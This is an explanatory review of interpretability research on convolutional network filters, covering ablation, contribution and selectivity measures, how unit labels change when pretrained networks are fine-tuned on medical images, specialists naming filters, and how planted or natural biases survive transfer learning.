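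Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether training had moved the selectivity from single units into combinations of units. They searched each layer for the weighted combination with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as they reduced the selectivity of single units, although it changed little in the last two convolutional layers. In most layers, the information about classes was therefore less concentrated in any one combination of units.

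These results show that a network can classify images well without strongly class-selective units. Ordinary networks may still use such units, and the ablation experiments indicate that they do. The added term acts on preferences for classes, so a network with low class selectivity could still contain many nameable detectors of edges, textures or fur.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that research on single units and heat maps relies too much on intuitions drawn from individual examples, and that this has sometimes produced illusory progress. They recommended using such intuitions to form hypotheses that experiments could refute. For instance, "this unit detects beds" is hard to refute if a few photographs of beds count as proof. It is easier to test whether removing the unit harms recognition of bedrooms more than removing a random direction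 does.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that for developers to use a falsifiable claim to correct a network, the claim must concern a stable unit, predict the effects of changing it, and include clear criteria for success or failure. It says causal methods come closer to this standard than earlier work but still have structural limitations. Zhou and colleagues' study meets part of the standard, since their classifier predicted the worst-affected class for units in networks it had not been fitted to.

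### What a unit adds to the answer

Researchers can also estimate a unit's importance without removing it, for example from the size of its weights, but it is uncertain how well this works. Zhou and colleagues found that removing units with larger total weights did more damage. However, *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found little overlap between the largest individual weights and the most important ones.

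A more direct approach is to calculate how much a unit adds to the score for a class. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced a measure of this kind called conductance. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, developed the idea into a method called CODEC. The simplest version of a unit's contribution multiplies its activation $h_j$ by the gradient of the score $y$:

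$$c_j = h_j \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

Suppose one unit has an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.1, so it contributes 0.5 to the score. A second unit is far less active, with an activation of 1, but its gradient is 2, so it contributes 2. A third unit with an activation of 4 and a gradient of -0.5 contributes -2, so it counts against the class even though it responds strongly to the image.

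The gradient at a single point can misstate how much an activation contributes to the score. If the score is $\min(1, h)$ and the activation $h$ is 3, a small change in the activation has no effect, so the formula gives a contribution of 0. Yet setting the activation to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. Melander and colleagues therefore used Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps from a baseline to the actual value. The average gradient between 0 and 3 is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct contribution of 1.

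Researchers calculated how much each channel in selected layers of ResNet-50 contributed to the network's highest class score, for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In every layer examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. Many channels therefore respond to an image without much affecting its classification. In early layers, channels that added a lot to the score at some positions also tended to subtract a lot at others, but this link was weaker in later layers.

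CODEC then trains a sparse autoencoder on the contributions instead of the activations, to find groups of channels that act together. For the class "black widow", Melander and colleagues took the two groups most closely associated with the spider and removed the most heavily weighted channels, 2% of the total. Accuracy fell sharply on black widows but hardly changed on other classes. Across many classes, choosing channels by contribution instead of activation disabled the target class with fewer removals.

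This is good evidence that how active a filter is differs from how important it is, and it is a reason to study filters in groups. But a channel's contribution is only a number, so we can't tell from it what pattern the channel detects.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Filters are sufficient for an answer if activating them is enough to produce it, and necessary if the network can't give the answer without them. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested both properties in a small convolutional network with 224 filters, trained on CIFAR-10. For each class, they selected eight filters that responded more selectively to that class than to any other.

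To test sufficiency, the researchers took images of one class and multiplied the activations of another class's filters by 30, 50 or 70. The network switched to the second class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% when they amplified eight random filters. To test necessity, they set a class's eight filters to zero, using only images that the network had classified correctly. Accuracy fell by 38.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 when they zeroed random filters.

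The necessity result is more convincing than the amplification result, because multiplying activations by 30 or more creates conditions that no photograph would produce. But the selected filters are only partly necessary, since the network still classified 61.7% of the images correctly without them. For deer, removing the selected filters lowered accuracy by only 4.7 points more than removing random ones. Chouman and colleagues found that selectivity for deer was spread more evenly across filters.

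Prince, Alvarez and Konkle obtained similar results in networks trained without class labels (*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*). These networks developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words, and disabling each group impaired recognition in a different way.

Another recent study appears to contradict this, but it measured how well networks predict brain activity. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, examined 35 trained convolutional networks and transformers. To find units selective for faces, bodies and scenes, they used the kind of images that neuroscientists use to locate similar regions in the brain. They then used the networks' units to predict brain activity in people looking at photographs. Removing the selective units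 hardly affected the predictions, and using only those units made the predictions much worse.

Hu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a task. But the removal experiment measured how well the remaining units predicted brain activity, not how well the network classified images, so it doesn't count against the findings of Zhou and colleagues or Bau and colleagues. The study also found that the units classed as selective differed greatly between standard sets of test images, so whether a unit is called a "face unit" depends partly on the images that researchers use to find it.

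### How ablation can mislead

Removing units one at a time can miss units that matter if they are redundant. Suppose two units both detect beds, and a later layer computes $\min(1, u_1 + u_2)$. If both activations are 1, removing either unit leaves the result at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Leavitt and Morcos raise this objection to earlier ablation studies, and it is a good reason to remove groups of units, as Bau and colleagues did.

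Other parts of a network can make up for a missing component. Hu and colleagues found that later components in language models partly compensate as soon as an earlier one is removed. Further training allows a fuller recovery. Miao (2025) disabled units that specialised in particular tasks and found that retraining restored performance with those units still disabled. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a recovery to within four percentage points of the original performance after the removal of about 80% of the filters in the two most important layers. A unit can therefore be important to a network in its current state even if other parts could take over its role.

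Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance. As an example from neuroscience, Hu and colleagues note that suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the region. The sudden change disturbs other circuits, so the immediate effect doesn't show what the region itself does.

Setting a unit to zero may give later layers a combination of inputs that they never received during training. The network could then fail because the combination is unfamiliar, rather than because it lacks the information the unit carried. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's activations with their average did more damage than setting them to zero. This may be because zero is a common value after ReLU, whereas a constant average adds a weak signal for the unit's pattern to every image.

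Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss what such interventions can establish in language models, and the same reasoning applies to filters. If removing a component changes a model's behaviour, the component affects that behaviour under the conditions of the test. The result doesn't prove that the component is the only mechanism involved, or that removing it would have the same effect on other kinds of input.

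### Represented, used and explained

Hu and colleagues distinguish several claims that researchers often confuse. A unit may represent information that no later layer uses. If removing a unit changes the network's answer, the network uses that unit, but researchers may still not know what operation it performs. The table applies these distinctions to filters.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What researchers have shown for filters |
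|---|---|---|
| The unit represents a concept | Its activation varies with the concept across many images | Many units match a concept to some degree, but short descriptions account for little of their overall variation |
| The network uses the unit | Changing the unit changes the answer in the expected way | Some single units, and small groups of units, strongly affect particular classes |
| Researchers know the unit's role | Experiments rule out other explanations of what the unit does | Detailed accounts exist for a few families, such as curve detectors |

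The evidence supports the first claim for many of the filters that people can name, and the second for some of them. It comes closest to supporting the third for curve detectors, because *Curve Circuits* rebuilt them from an explicit account of their weights.

Removing the bed unit that Zhou and colleagues studied harms recognition of bedrooms, so the network uses the unit, but this result doesn't show how. The unit might raise the score for bedrooms directly, lower the score for similar rooms without beds, or help a later unit to recognise a bed beside a window. Each role would affect later layers differently, so researchers could tell them apart by changing the unit's activation and measuring which later units respond.

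## What happens to filters when a pretrained network is reused

Most of the networks in the ablation experiments were still performing the task they were trained on. If a unit was labelled "dog face" when the network classified ImageNet photographs, that label may be wrong after the network is adapted to X-rays.

### General and specific layers

First-layer filters look much the same in almost every network trained on photographs, while in the last layer each unit stands for one class of the original task. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured where between the first and last layers the features stop being useful for other tasks.

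Yosinski et al. (2014) divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, with 500 classes and about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet on each half. For each $n$ from 1 to 7, they then copied the first $n$ layers of the network trained on A, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights.

Yosinski and colleagues call the features in the copied layers general to the extent that they work for task B. The layers are general if the new network is as accurate as one trained entirely on B (62.5%), and may be specific to task A if it is less accurate. Both words describe how features perform on a particular pair of tasks, so a filter can be general for photographs of animals and still useless for X-rays.

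Performance can drop because the copied features are specialised or because layers that trained together have been separated. Neighbouring layers adjust to each other during training, and training new upper layers may not recover an arrangement that works with the frozen ones. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation. To measure it, they froze layers copied from the network trained on B and retrained the upper layers on B. Because the task was the same, specialisation could not explain any drop in performance.

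| Layers copied and frozen | Loss when copied from B and retrained on B | Loss when copied from A and retrained on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 1–2 | None | Almost none |
| 1–3 | Some | Slight, mainly from broken co-adaptation |
| 1–4 or 1–5 | Largest | Clear, mainly from broken co-adaptation |
| 1–6 or 1–7 | Almost none | Clear, mainly from specialised features |

Fine-tuning the copied layers removed these losses. Networks that started from A and had every layer fine-tuned on B were more accurate than the network trained only on B, by 1.6% on average and by 2.1% when they started with at least five copied layers. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because networks trained equally long on B alone did not improve in the same way.

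Random halves of ImageNet are very similar. ImageNet contains 13 kinds of cat, for example, so each half gets about six or seven. Yosinski and colleagues therefore also split the dataset into 551 classes of man-made things and 449 of natural ones. When they froze the first seven layers, the loss of accuracy was 25%, compared with 8% for random halves. Features from the dissimilar half still worked better than random filters, which left accuracy close to chance when used in three or more layers.

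This experiment suggests that a hospital can rely on the first layers more than the last, because X-rays differ from ImageNet photographs more than furniture differs from fruit. But it doesn't measure whether people can interpret the filters. A general filter may detect something nobody can name, and some filters that are easy to interpret, such as a dog-face detector, may be specific to the original task.

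### Retinal photographs and chest X-rays

*Transfusion* (Raghu et al., 2019) tested how much ImageNet pretraining helps with medical images. It compared fine-tuned networks with networks that started from random weights, using about 250,000 photographs of the retina and 223,000 chest X-rays. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.

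On the retinal photographs, a pretrained ResNet-50 scored 96.7% and one trained from random weights scored 96.4%. On the X-rays, pretraining slightly helped with some conditions and slightly hurt with others. A simple convolutional network about one twentieth the size of ResNet-50 scored 95.8% on the retinal photographs with or without pretraining.

Raghu and colleagues compared each layer before and after fine-tuning to find out which features survived. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of units in the two versions that correlate most strongly. Pretrained networks stayed clearly closer to their starting point than randomly initialised ones only in the lowest two stages, so they concluded that meaningful reuse was mostly confined to those stages.

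In a control experiment, the first layer of ResNet-50 changed little during training even when it started from random weights. A filter may therefore look the same after fine-tuning because the network had more filters than it needed, not because the filter was useful. In a much smaller network, training on retinal photographs erased some of the edge detectors inherited from ImageNet.

Pretrained networks also learned the medical tasks faster, and part of this advantage had nothing to do with features. Raghu and colleagues calculated the mean $\mu_\ell$ and variance $\sigma_\ell^2$ of the pretrained weights in each layer $\ell$, then replaced every weight with a random number from the same distribution:

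$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_\ell, \sigma_\ell^2)$$

The vertical-edge filter from the first section has three weights of -1, three of 0 and three of 1, so their mean is 0 and their variance 0.67. Nine random weights with the same mean and variance would have about the same scale but almost certainly wouldn't detect edges. Networks that inherited only the scale still trained considerably faster than networks with ordinary random weights. They were also more accurate when there were few images, as these ResNet-50 scores on the retinal task show.

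| Training images | Ordinary random weights | Pretrained scale only | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 images, matching only the scale of the pretrained weights gave 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining added. Among the learned features, those in the first layer sped up training the most, but artificial edge filters in that layer, with the rest of the network left random, worked as well as copying the pretrained first layer. In such a case, cataloguing the ImageNet network's dog and wheel detectors would explain little about why pretraining helped.

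### Shuffling the images

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang separated the same two kinds of benefit by changing the images instead of the weights. They cut each 224×224-pixel image into equal square blocks and shuffled them. Shuffling 784 blocks of 8×8 pixels scatters a wheel across the picture but preserves short edges inside each block. With single-pixel blocks, only the set of pixel colours remains. In the most extreme version, they also shuffled the red, green and blue values independently, which made colour detectors useless too.

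They then trained networks on the shuffled images, starting from either pretrained or random weights, and measured the advantage of pretraining as

$$100 \times \frac{A_{\text{pretrained}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{pretrained}}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy on test images. If pretraining raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, the advantage is 25%. For photographs and clip art, the advantage shrank as the blocks became smaller, as one would expect if inherited features were responsible for much of it. For quick line drawings, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, it did not shrink steadily. Pretrained networks also kept learning quickly at every block size, while networks with random weights slowed down sharply. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that features matter a great deal when the new images resemble the old ones, but that pretraining also helps in ways that don't depend on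 visual structure.

They also fine-tuned ResNet-50 on unshuffled chest X-rays and measured how similarly pairs of networks arranged the same images at each stage. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is 1 for identical arrangements and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Networks compared | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and original ImageNet network | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
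| Two fine-tuned from the same weights | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Two trained from random weights | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The first-stage value in the last row is surprisingly low, given that Li and colleagues found close matches at that stage between ImageNet networks with different random starts. The pattern is therefore more informative than the exact values. Fine-tuning changed the late stages far more than the early ones, and two fine-tuned copies of one network also differed most in the last stage. If two hospitals fine-tune the same network separately, neither can safely use the other's labels for late units.

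### Smaller medical datasets

Both studies used large medical datasets, and later work has shown how much this affected the results. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) compared the same three starting points as Raghu and colleagues on five datasets. The table shows the results for ResNet-50. Scores are comparable only within a row because some datasets use different measures. The distance column measures how much each dataset's images differ from ImageNet's, based on the statistics of a network's activations.

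| Dataset | Images | Distance from ImageNet | Random weights | Pretrained scale only | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 3,662 | 160 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 155 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 |
| Skin lesions | 25,331 | 141 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 181 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 327,680 | 202 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

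Pretraining added little on the two largest datasets, and nearly all of the gain on the tissue images came from scale. On skin lesions it added 0.131, none of it from scale. Matsoukas and colleagues say their findings don't contradict the earlier ones, which came from an unusual case with a large dataset very unlike ImageNet. Inherited features mattered in nearly every other case.

They also revised the claim that only the lowest layers are worth reusing. They copied pretrained weights up to a certain depth and, in the layers above, matched only the scale of the pretrained weights. On the smaller datasets, convolutional networks improved a little with each additional layer copied, so late filters can be useful for medical images too.

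Five datasets can't fully separate the effect of size from that of similarity to ImageNet, because the two largest are also the least similar. Raghu and colleagues varied the number of retinal photographs, and their results suggest that size matters by itself. The advantage of a pretrained ResNet-50 fell from 2.4 points with 5,000 images to 0.1 with 100,000.

Vision transformers depended much more on inherited features. On chest X-rays, the transformer DeiT-S scored 0.734 with the pretrained scale alone and 0.792 with the pretrained weights, a gain about ten times that of ResNet-50. Feature reuse in DeiT-S was concentrated in the early layers. Matsoukas and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data to learn good features because their design has fewer built-in assumptions about images. Conclusions about reuse in transformers therefore may not apply to convolutional networks.

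### Following units from one task to another

None of these measurements shows whether a particular unit still detects the same thing. For example, CKA ignores rotations of a layer's axes, so it would have rated Bau and colleagues' rotated AlexNet layer as identical to the original, even though its units matched far fewer concepts. A low CKA value shows that a layer has changed, but its unit labels may no longer hold even when the value is 1.

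In the longer account of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an AlexNet trained on ImageNet to classify the 365 kinds of scene in Places, and fine-tuned another from Places to ImageNet. They labeled the 256 units in the last convolutional layer by concept before and after fine-tuning. From ImageNet to Places, 139 units (54%) kept the same concept, and 135 (53%) did in the other direction.

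The 117 units that changed between ImageNet and Places usually kept some of their old pattern. The table shows what their old and new concepts had in common.

| What the two concepts shared | Units |
|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colour | 18 |
| Similar type of object | 13 |
| Nothing clear | 8 |

Two dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. A unit that detected white dogs became a waterfall detector, after first matching "white" best and then "crystalline". In the network pretrained on Places and then retrained on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors, as expected, since many of ImageNet's classes are dogs.

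These numbers are only a rough guide to how often units keep their meaning. A tiny change can alter a unit's label if two concepts fit it almost equally well. A unit can also keep the label "dog" while the breed it responds to most strongly changes. Zhou and colleagues did not report how many labels would have changed if the network had continued training on its original images. ImageNet and Places both consist of everyday photographs, so fewer labels might stay the same if the network were retrained on medical scans.

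Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, made a similar comparison with feature visualisation. They synthesised images for the 7,280 units of an InceptionV1 before and after fine-tuning all its layers on more than 200,000 photographs of faces. In the layers below mixed3c, fine-tuning mainly changed the colours that units preferred and rarely changed the patterns. In the middle layers, some detectors for parts of animal faces became detectors for parts of human faces. The size of the pattern that a unit preferred tended to stay the same.

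In a separate run, features typical of human faces appeared after the network had trained on only 100 to 600 photographs, so a developer can't assume that a unit's label still applies after brief fine-tuning. The team based these observations on visual inspection and says they need quantitative tests. Similar synthesised images before and after fine-tuning also don't prove that a unit has kept its function.

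### Face filters without a face class

A pretrained network may already have filters for the subject of a new task, even if none of its training labels covered that subject. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include none for people or faces. In *Representation of categories in filters of deep neural networks*, Malakhova looked for face-selective filters in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, using test images of human faces, dogs, cars, and objects that look like faces.

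For each filter, Malakhova took the highest activation in each image, rescaled these values to run from 0 to 1, and calculated the share that came from one category:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\sum_{\text{category}} A}{\sum_{\text{all images}} A}$$

If a filter's rescaled activations add up to 12 for faces and 8 for everything else, its selectivity for faces is 12/20 = 0.6. Face-selective filters appeared in the last convolutional blocks and were more numerous in the fully connected layers above. Dog-selective filters were more common than face-selective ones, which is consistent with ImageNet's many dog classes.

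The filter counts are weak evidence, because the test set had only 300 images and the threshold for selectivity was 0.01, whereas a filter with no preference among four equally common categories would score 0.25. It is still plausible that some filters detect people, because many ImageNet photographs contain people and detecting them may help to identify, say, a musical instrument.

Szabó and colleagues nevertheless think their network learned its face features mostly during fine-tuning. ImageNet contains faces, but at a very different size from the close-ups in their new collection, and the synthesised images for higher layers rarely looked like faces before fine-tuning. Both findings could be true if the network already had detectors for small faces, or for faces in general, and fine-tuning added detectors for the details of large ones.

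### Fewer concepts in late layers

Fine-tuning on a narrow task may also reduce the variety of things a network's units detect. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, fine-tuned three vision transformers and a ResNet-50 on photographs of 200 bird species and on microscope images of eight types of blood cell. They used CLIP-Dissect to name the units and counted the distinct names in each layer. Their published averages for fine-tuning cover only the transformers.

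After fine-tuning, the late layers of the transformers represented fewer distinct concepts. In the blood-cell models, the share of units labelled as colours or textures rose, while the shares for objects, activities, and plants and animals fell. In the bird models, colour units became more common, but the category that includes birds grew only slightly on average. The concepts in DINOv2, the most accurate model on birds, hardly changed for that task, which suggests that the model already had most of the features it needed.

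CLIP-Dissect named the units using a list of common English words and everyday images (ImageNet and Broden), rather than only images of birds or blood cells. This matters most for the blood-cell models. If a unit had learned to detect the shape of a cell nucleus, the collection might not contain an image of one, and CLIP-Dissect might label the unit "purple" or "dotted". Some of the apparent shift towards colours and textures could come from testing the units on the wrong images. The counts also leave out more than half of the units, because Dorszewski and colleagues kept only names that matched better than the average for their layer.

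Some evidence from convolutional networks supports this, though it consists of images. When Szabó and colleagues fine-tuned InceptionV1 on small collections of flowers or pets, many units in the higher layers had almost indistinguishable synthesised images. Punjabi and Katsaggelos, in *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training*, fine-tuned a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet to distinguish only tree frogs, flamingos, pool tables and hamburgers. The synthesised images for these classes had less detail than those from the original network, although the new training photographs also came from ImageNet. Green, pink and a few simple shapes may be almost enough to distinguish the four classes.

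### Small changes to the weights

Recent work on transformers gives a more reassuring picture. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, studied a CLIP vision transformer before and after fine-tuning on flowers, pets and birds. They examined its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between patches of the image. A matrix $W$ determines what information each head can pass on, and it can be split into

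$$W = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

where the columns of $V$ are the directions that the head writes to, and $\Sigma$ contains their strengths. If a head has one direction for petals with strength 5 and another for leaves with strength 3, fine-tuning might change the strengths to 6 and 2 and leave the directions alone.

In the last four layers, the directions stayed nearly the same whether Gentile and colleagues updated all the weights or used a method that makes only limited changes. To examine the small differences, they subtracted the old matrices from the new ones, split the result into directions in the same way, and described each direction in words. A language model judged most of them relevant to the new task. The flower model's descriptions included "alpine flowers", and the pet model's included "english bulldog". They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes the strength of existing features.

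This result may not extend to a hospital's convolutional network. Such networks have no direct counterpart to attention heads, and the study did not cover the feed-forward block in each transformer layer. Flowers, pets and birds are also common subjects in the captioned images used to train CLIP. Dorszewski and colleagues found that concepts shifted more for blood cells than for birds.

Small changes in weights can also have large effects. If every input to a 3×3 filter in the last stage of ResNet-50 is 1 and each of its 4,608 weights rises by 0.001, the filter's output rises by about 4.6. In Neyshabur and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the fine-tuned network's weights were at a distance of 237 from the ImageNet weights, compared with 598 for a network trained from scratch. Yet the fine-tuned network's last stage had a similarity of only 0.05 to the original. To check whether a label still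 holds, a developer should therefore compare activations as well as weights.

### When an old label still holds

A unit's label is most reliable if the developer has frozen the unit and everything below it, including the averages that batch normalisation uses, because the unit then gives exactly the same feature map for the same image as before. But the label may still be useless for the new images. Chest X-rays contain no dogs, so a radiologist can't use the name "dog face" to work out what activates the unit in them. A hospital that reuses the network needs to look at the unit's responses to its own scans and probably give the unit a second name.

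If the developer has fine-tuned the filters, labels for edges and simple patterns in the first layers will probably still apply, though the preferred colours may have changed. Labels in the last layers need checking, because nearly half of them changed in AlexNet even between two collections of everyday photographs.

The check is fairly easy if the developer keeps a copy of the original network, because each unit has the same place in both versions and doesn't need to be matched. The developer runs the same images through both networks and correlates each unit's activations before and after fine-tuning. The images should include both the hospital's scans and photographs like those the old label was based on.

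The comparison shouldn't rely on top-activating images, which can stay the same while weaker responses change. An invented dog detector shows how.

| Image | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Wolf | Fox | Horse | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation before fine-tuning | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Activation after fine-tuning | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The correlation over all six images is fairly high, at 0.75, because the two dogs are still the top images. Over the other four images it is -0.96, because the unit's weaker responses have shifted from dog-like animals to farm animals. The developer should therefore calculate the correlation separately for weaker responses and look at the images whose activations changed most. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* uses a similar display to compare networks, and leaves out the ten strongest images so that they don't hide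 the differences.

Some labels would change even without a new task. To estimate how many, the developer can continue training the original network on ImageNet for the same number of steps and label its filters again, much as Yosinski and colleagues retrained networks on their original dataset, B, to isolate co-adaptation. If 10% of the labels change in this control and 45% change after fine-tuning on scans, most of the change after fine-tuning is due to the new task. Yan and colleagues' method of resampling the images can also show which labels were unstable from the start.

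Even a label that passes these checks describes only what the unit detects. Replacing the final layer invalidates earlier measurements of the unit's importance, so the developer has to repeat the ablation tests on the new task. Measuring accuracy won't reveal changes in what the network relies on. Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, found that GoogLeNet relied on blurry backgrounds as much as on orange and black fur to recognise tigers. After they fine-tuned it on images of tiger-related concepts, it focused more on the animal, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

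## Whether specialists can read and correct inherited filters

Most people who named filters in the earlier studies were online workers or computer scientists looking at everyday photographs. A hospital with a fine-tuned network needs to know whether its own specialists can recognise signs of disease in the filters, and whether doing so helps them find and repair faults in the network.

### Radiologists and mammogram filters

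In *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet to classify mammogram patches as normal, benign or malignant. The training labels gave only these three categories, not the signs that radiologists look for.

The last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, too many for experts to examine, so the team kept the 20 units that were most often influential for each class, 60 in total. They estimated each unit's influence on an answer by multiplying its highest activation in the image by its weight for the class. This estimate is rough because the network uses the average of each feature map, not its maximum. For example, a unit with one activation of 10 in a 7×7 map and zeros elsewhere has an average of only 0.2, while a unit with activations of 5 everywhere has an average of 5. If their weights are equal, the estimate still ranks the first unit higher.

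A radiologist and a medical physicist looked at dozens of patches that strongly activated each unit, and could see the whole mammogram for context. For 45 of the 60 units, at least one of them named a medical phenomenon, such as "benign vascular calcifications" or "edge of a mass with circumscribed margins". The published examples correspond to categories in BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for mammogram reports, but Wu and colleagues don't report what share of all the names do. Instead, they measured how similar the names were to the words in radiologists' reports on the same images. The similarity score was 0.627 for the most influential unit and 0.533 for the top eight. They give no score for mismatched reports, so it is hard to tell how much of the similarity comes from vocabulary common to all mammogram reports.

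The other 15 units had no name, and the experts did not examine the remaining 1,988. Across all images, the 20 units chosen for the malignant class made up 76% of the eight most influential units per image. The figure for the normal class was only 59%. Wu and colleagues also built explanations that list up to five influential units for each mammogram, but these include only named units. If the network relied on a scanner artefact that neither expert recognised, the explanation would omit it.

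A companion study by Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, covered 134 units from four fine-tuned networks, including AlexNet and VGG-16. Two radiologists and a physicist found many units that responded to a single known sign, such as masses with spiky edges. Other units mixed masses with calcifications, and some had no clear connection with breast cancer, such as one that responded to the chest muscle.

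These studies show that specialists can find familiar signs in filters originally trained on everyday photographs. But the names are based on the image patches that activated each unit most strongly, and neither study tested whether the specialists could predict a unit's response to new scans.

### Named features in pathology

Recent medical studies now mostly examine sparse autoencoder features in transformers instead of single units. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) studies prostate biopsies, which pathologists grade by the shape and arrangement of the glands, classifying tumour regions as pattern 3, 4 or 5.

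The team trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the activations of UNI2-h, a transformer pretrained on microscope images of tissue. They then continued training it on 812 tissue samples in which three readers had outlined structures such as cribriform glands, which look like sieves. A small layer learned to predict, for each patch of tissue, what fraction of the readers had marked each structure, and a penalty limited how many features the layer could use. The features it kept for each structure were named after that structure.

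This named 69 features and left 1,979 unnamed. Without further training, the features for cribriform glands detected them in biopsies from another hospital with an AUC of 0.849. To find out whether the grading network used the named features, Zafeiriou and colleagues set them to zero. Predictions of the corresponding patterns fell by 49% to 98%. Each removal had a larger effect than any of 20 random removals of equally active unnamed features.

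This is stronger evidence than the mammogram studies provide, because it tests both what the features detect and whether the network uses them. However, the readers' outlines helped shape the features, so the result doesn't show that a pathologist could have named the features of the original network. Three of the nine outlined structures were also too rare to model reliably, and rare signs may be the ones a hospital most needs help with.

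Features can be named without specialists. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten features recovered 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks, but the paper used a language model to judge whether each feature had a single meaning.

### Faults that survive adaptation

A developer can check new training images carefully and still end up with a faulty network. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with a simple model that has one weight per pixel. Each training step changes the weights by

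$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\big(\sigma(w\cdot x) - y\big)\,x$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ is the correct answer, $\sigma(w \cdot x)$ is the model's answer and $\eta$ is the step size. If a pixel is 0 in every new image, the change to its weight is always 0. A weight of 5 from the old task is still 5 after fine-tuning, and it will affect the answer as soon as that pixel lights up.

To test this in deep networks, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs and pretrained a ResNet-18 on the result. They then adapted the network to other datasets without the square. When they added the square to test images, the adapted network often misclassified images it had previously got right. The effect was strongest when they froze the filters and weaker when they fine-tuned the whole network. Other network designs were less affected after full fine-tuning.

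The team also tried to remove the fault by scattering yellow squares at random over the new training images, so that the squares no longer predicted anything. This worked with full fine-tuning but not with frozen filters.

Faults that arose more naturally also transferred. One network was trained to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which most of the dogs, but none of the cats, appeared with people. After fine-tuning on photographs without people, its predictions still depended on whether a person was present. Standard ImageNet networks also passed on faults that nobody had planted. When Salman and colleagues laid a chain-link pattern over CIFAR-10 photographs, the predictions of networks adapted from ImageNet shifted heavily towards one class, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were unaffected.

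*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) warns that networks pretrained without labels can spread such faults to many medical tasks at once.

### An inherited filter in a chest X-ray network

Salman and colleagues had to decide which patterns to test. *DORA* (2022) describes a way to find suspicious units without a list of likely faults. It synthesises images that strongly activate each unit, shows them to the other units in the layer, and compares the responses. For units $i$ and $j$, let $r_{ij}$ contain the average activations of both units on the images made for $i$, and $r_{ji}$ their averages on the images made for $j$. The distance between the units is

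$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{1 - \cos(r_{ij}, r_{ji})}$$

Two detectors for similar dogs that give (10, 8) and (8, 10) are 0.11 apart, while a dog detector and a ship detector that give (10, 0) and (0, 10) are 0.71 apart. A person then inspects the units that are unusually far from the rest.

In a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, one of these outliers, unit 768, responded to Chinese characters. To check this, the researchers added random characters to 998 photographs, and the unit's activation separated the altered photographs from the originals. They repeated the check after fine-tuning the network on CheXpert, a collection of about 224,000 chest X-rays, and the unit still detected the characters.

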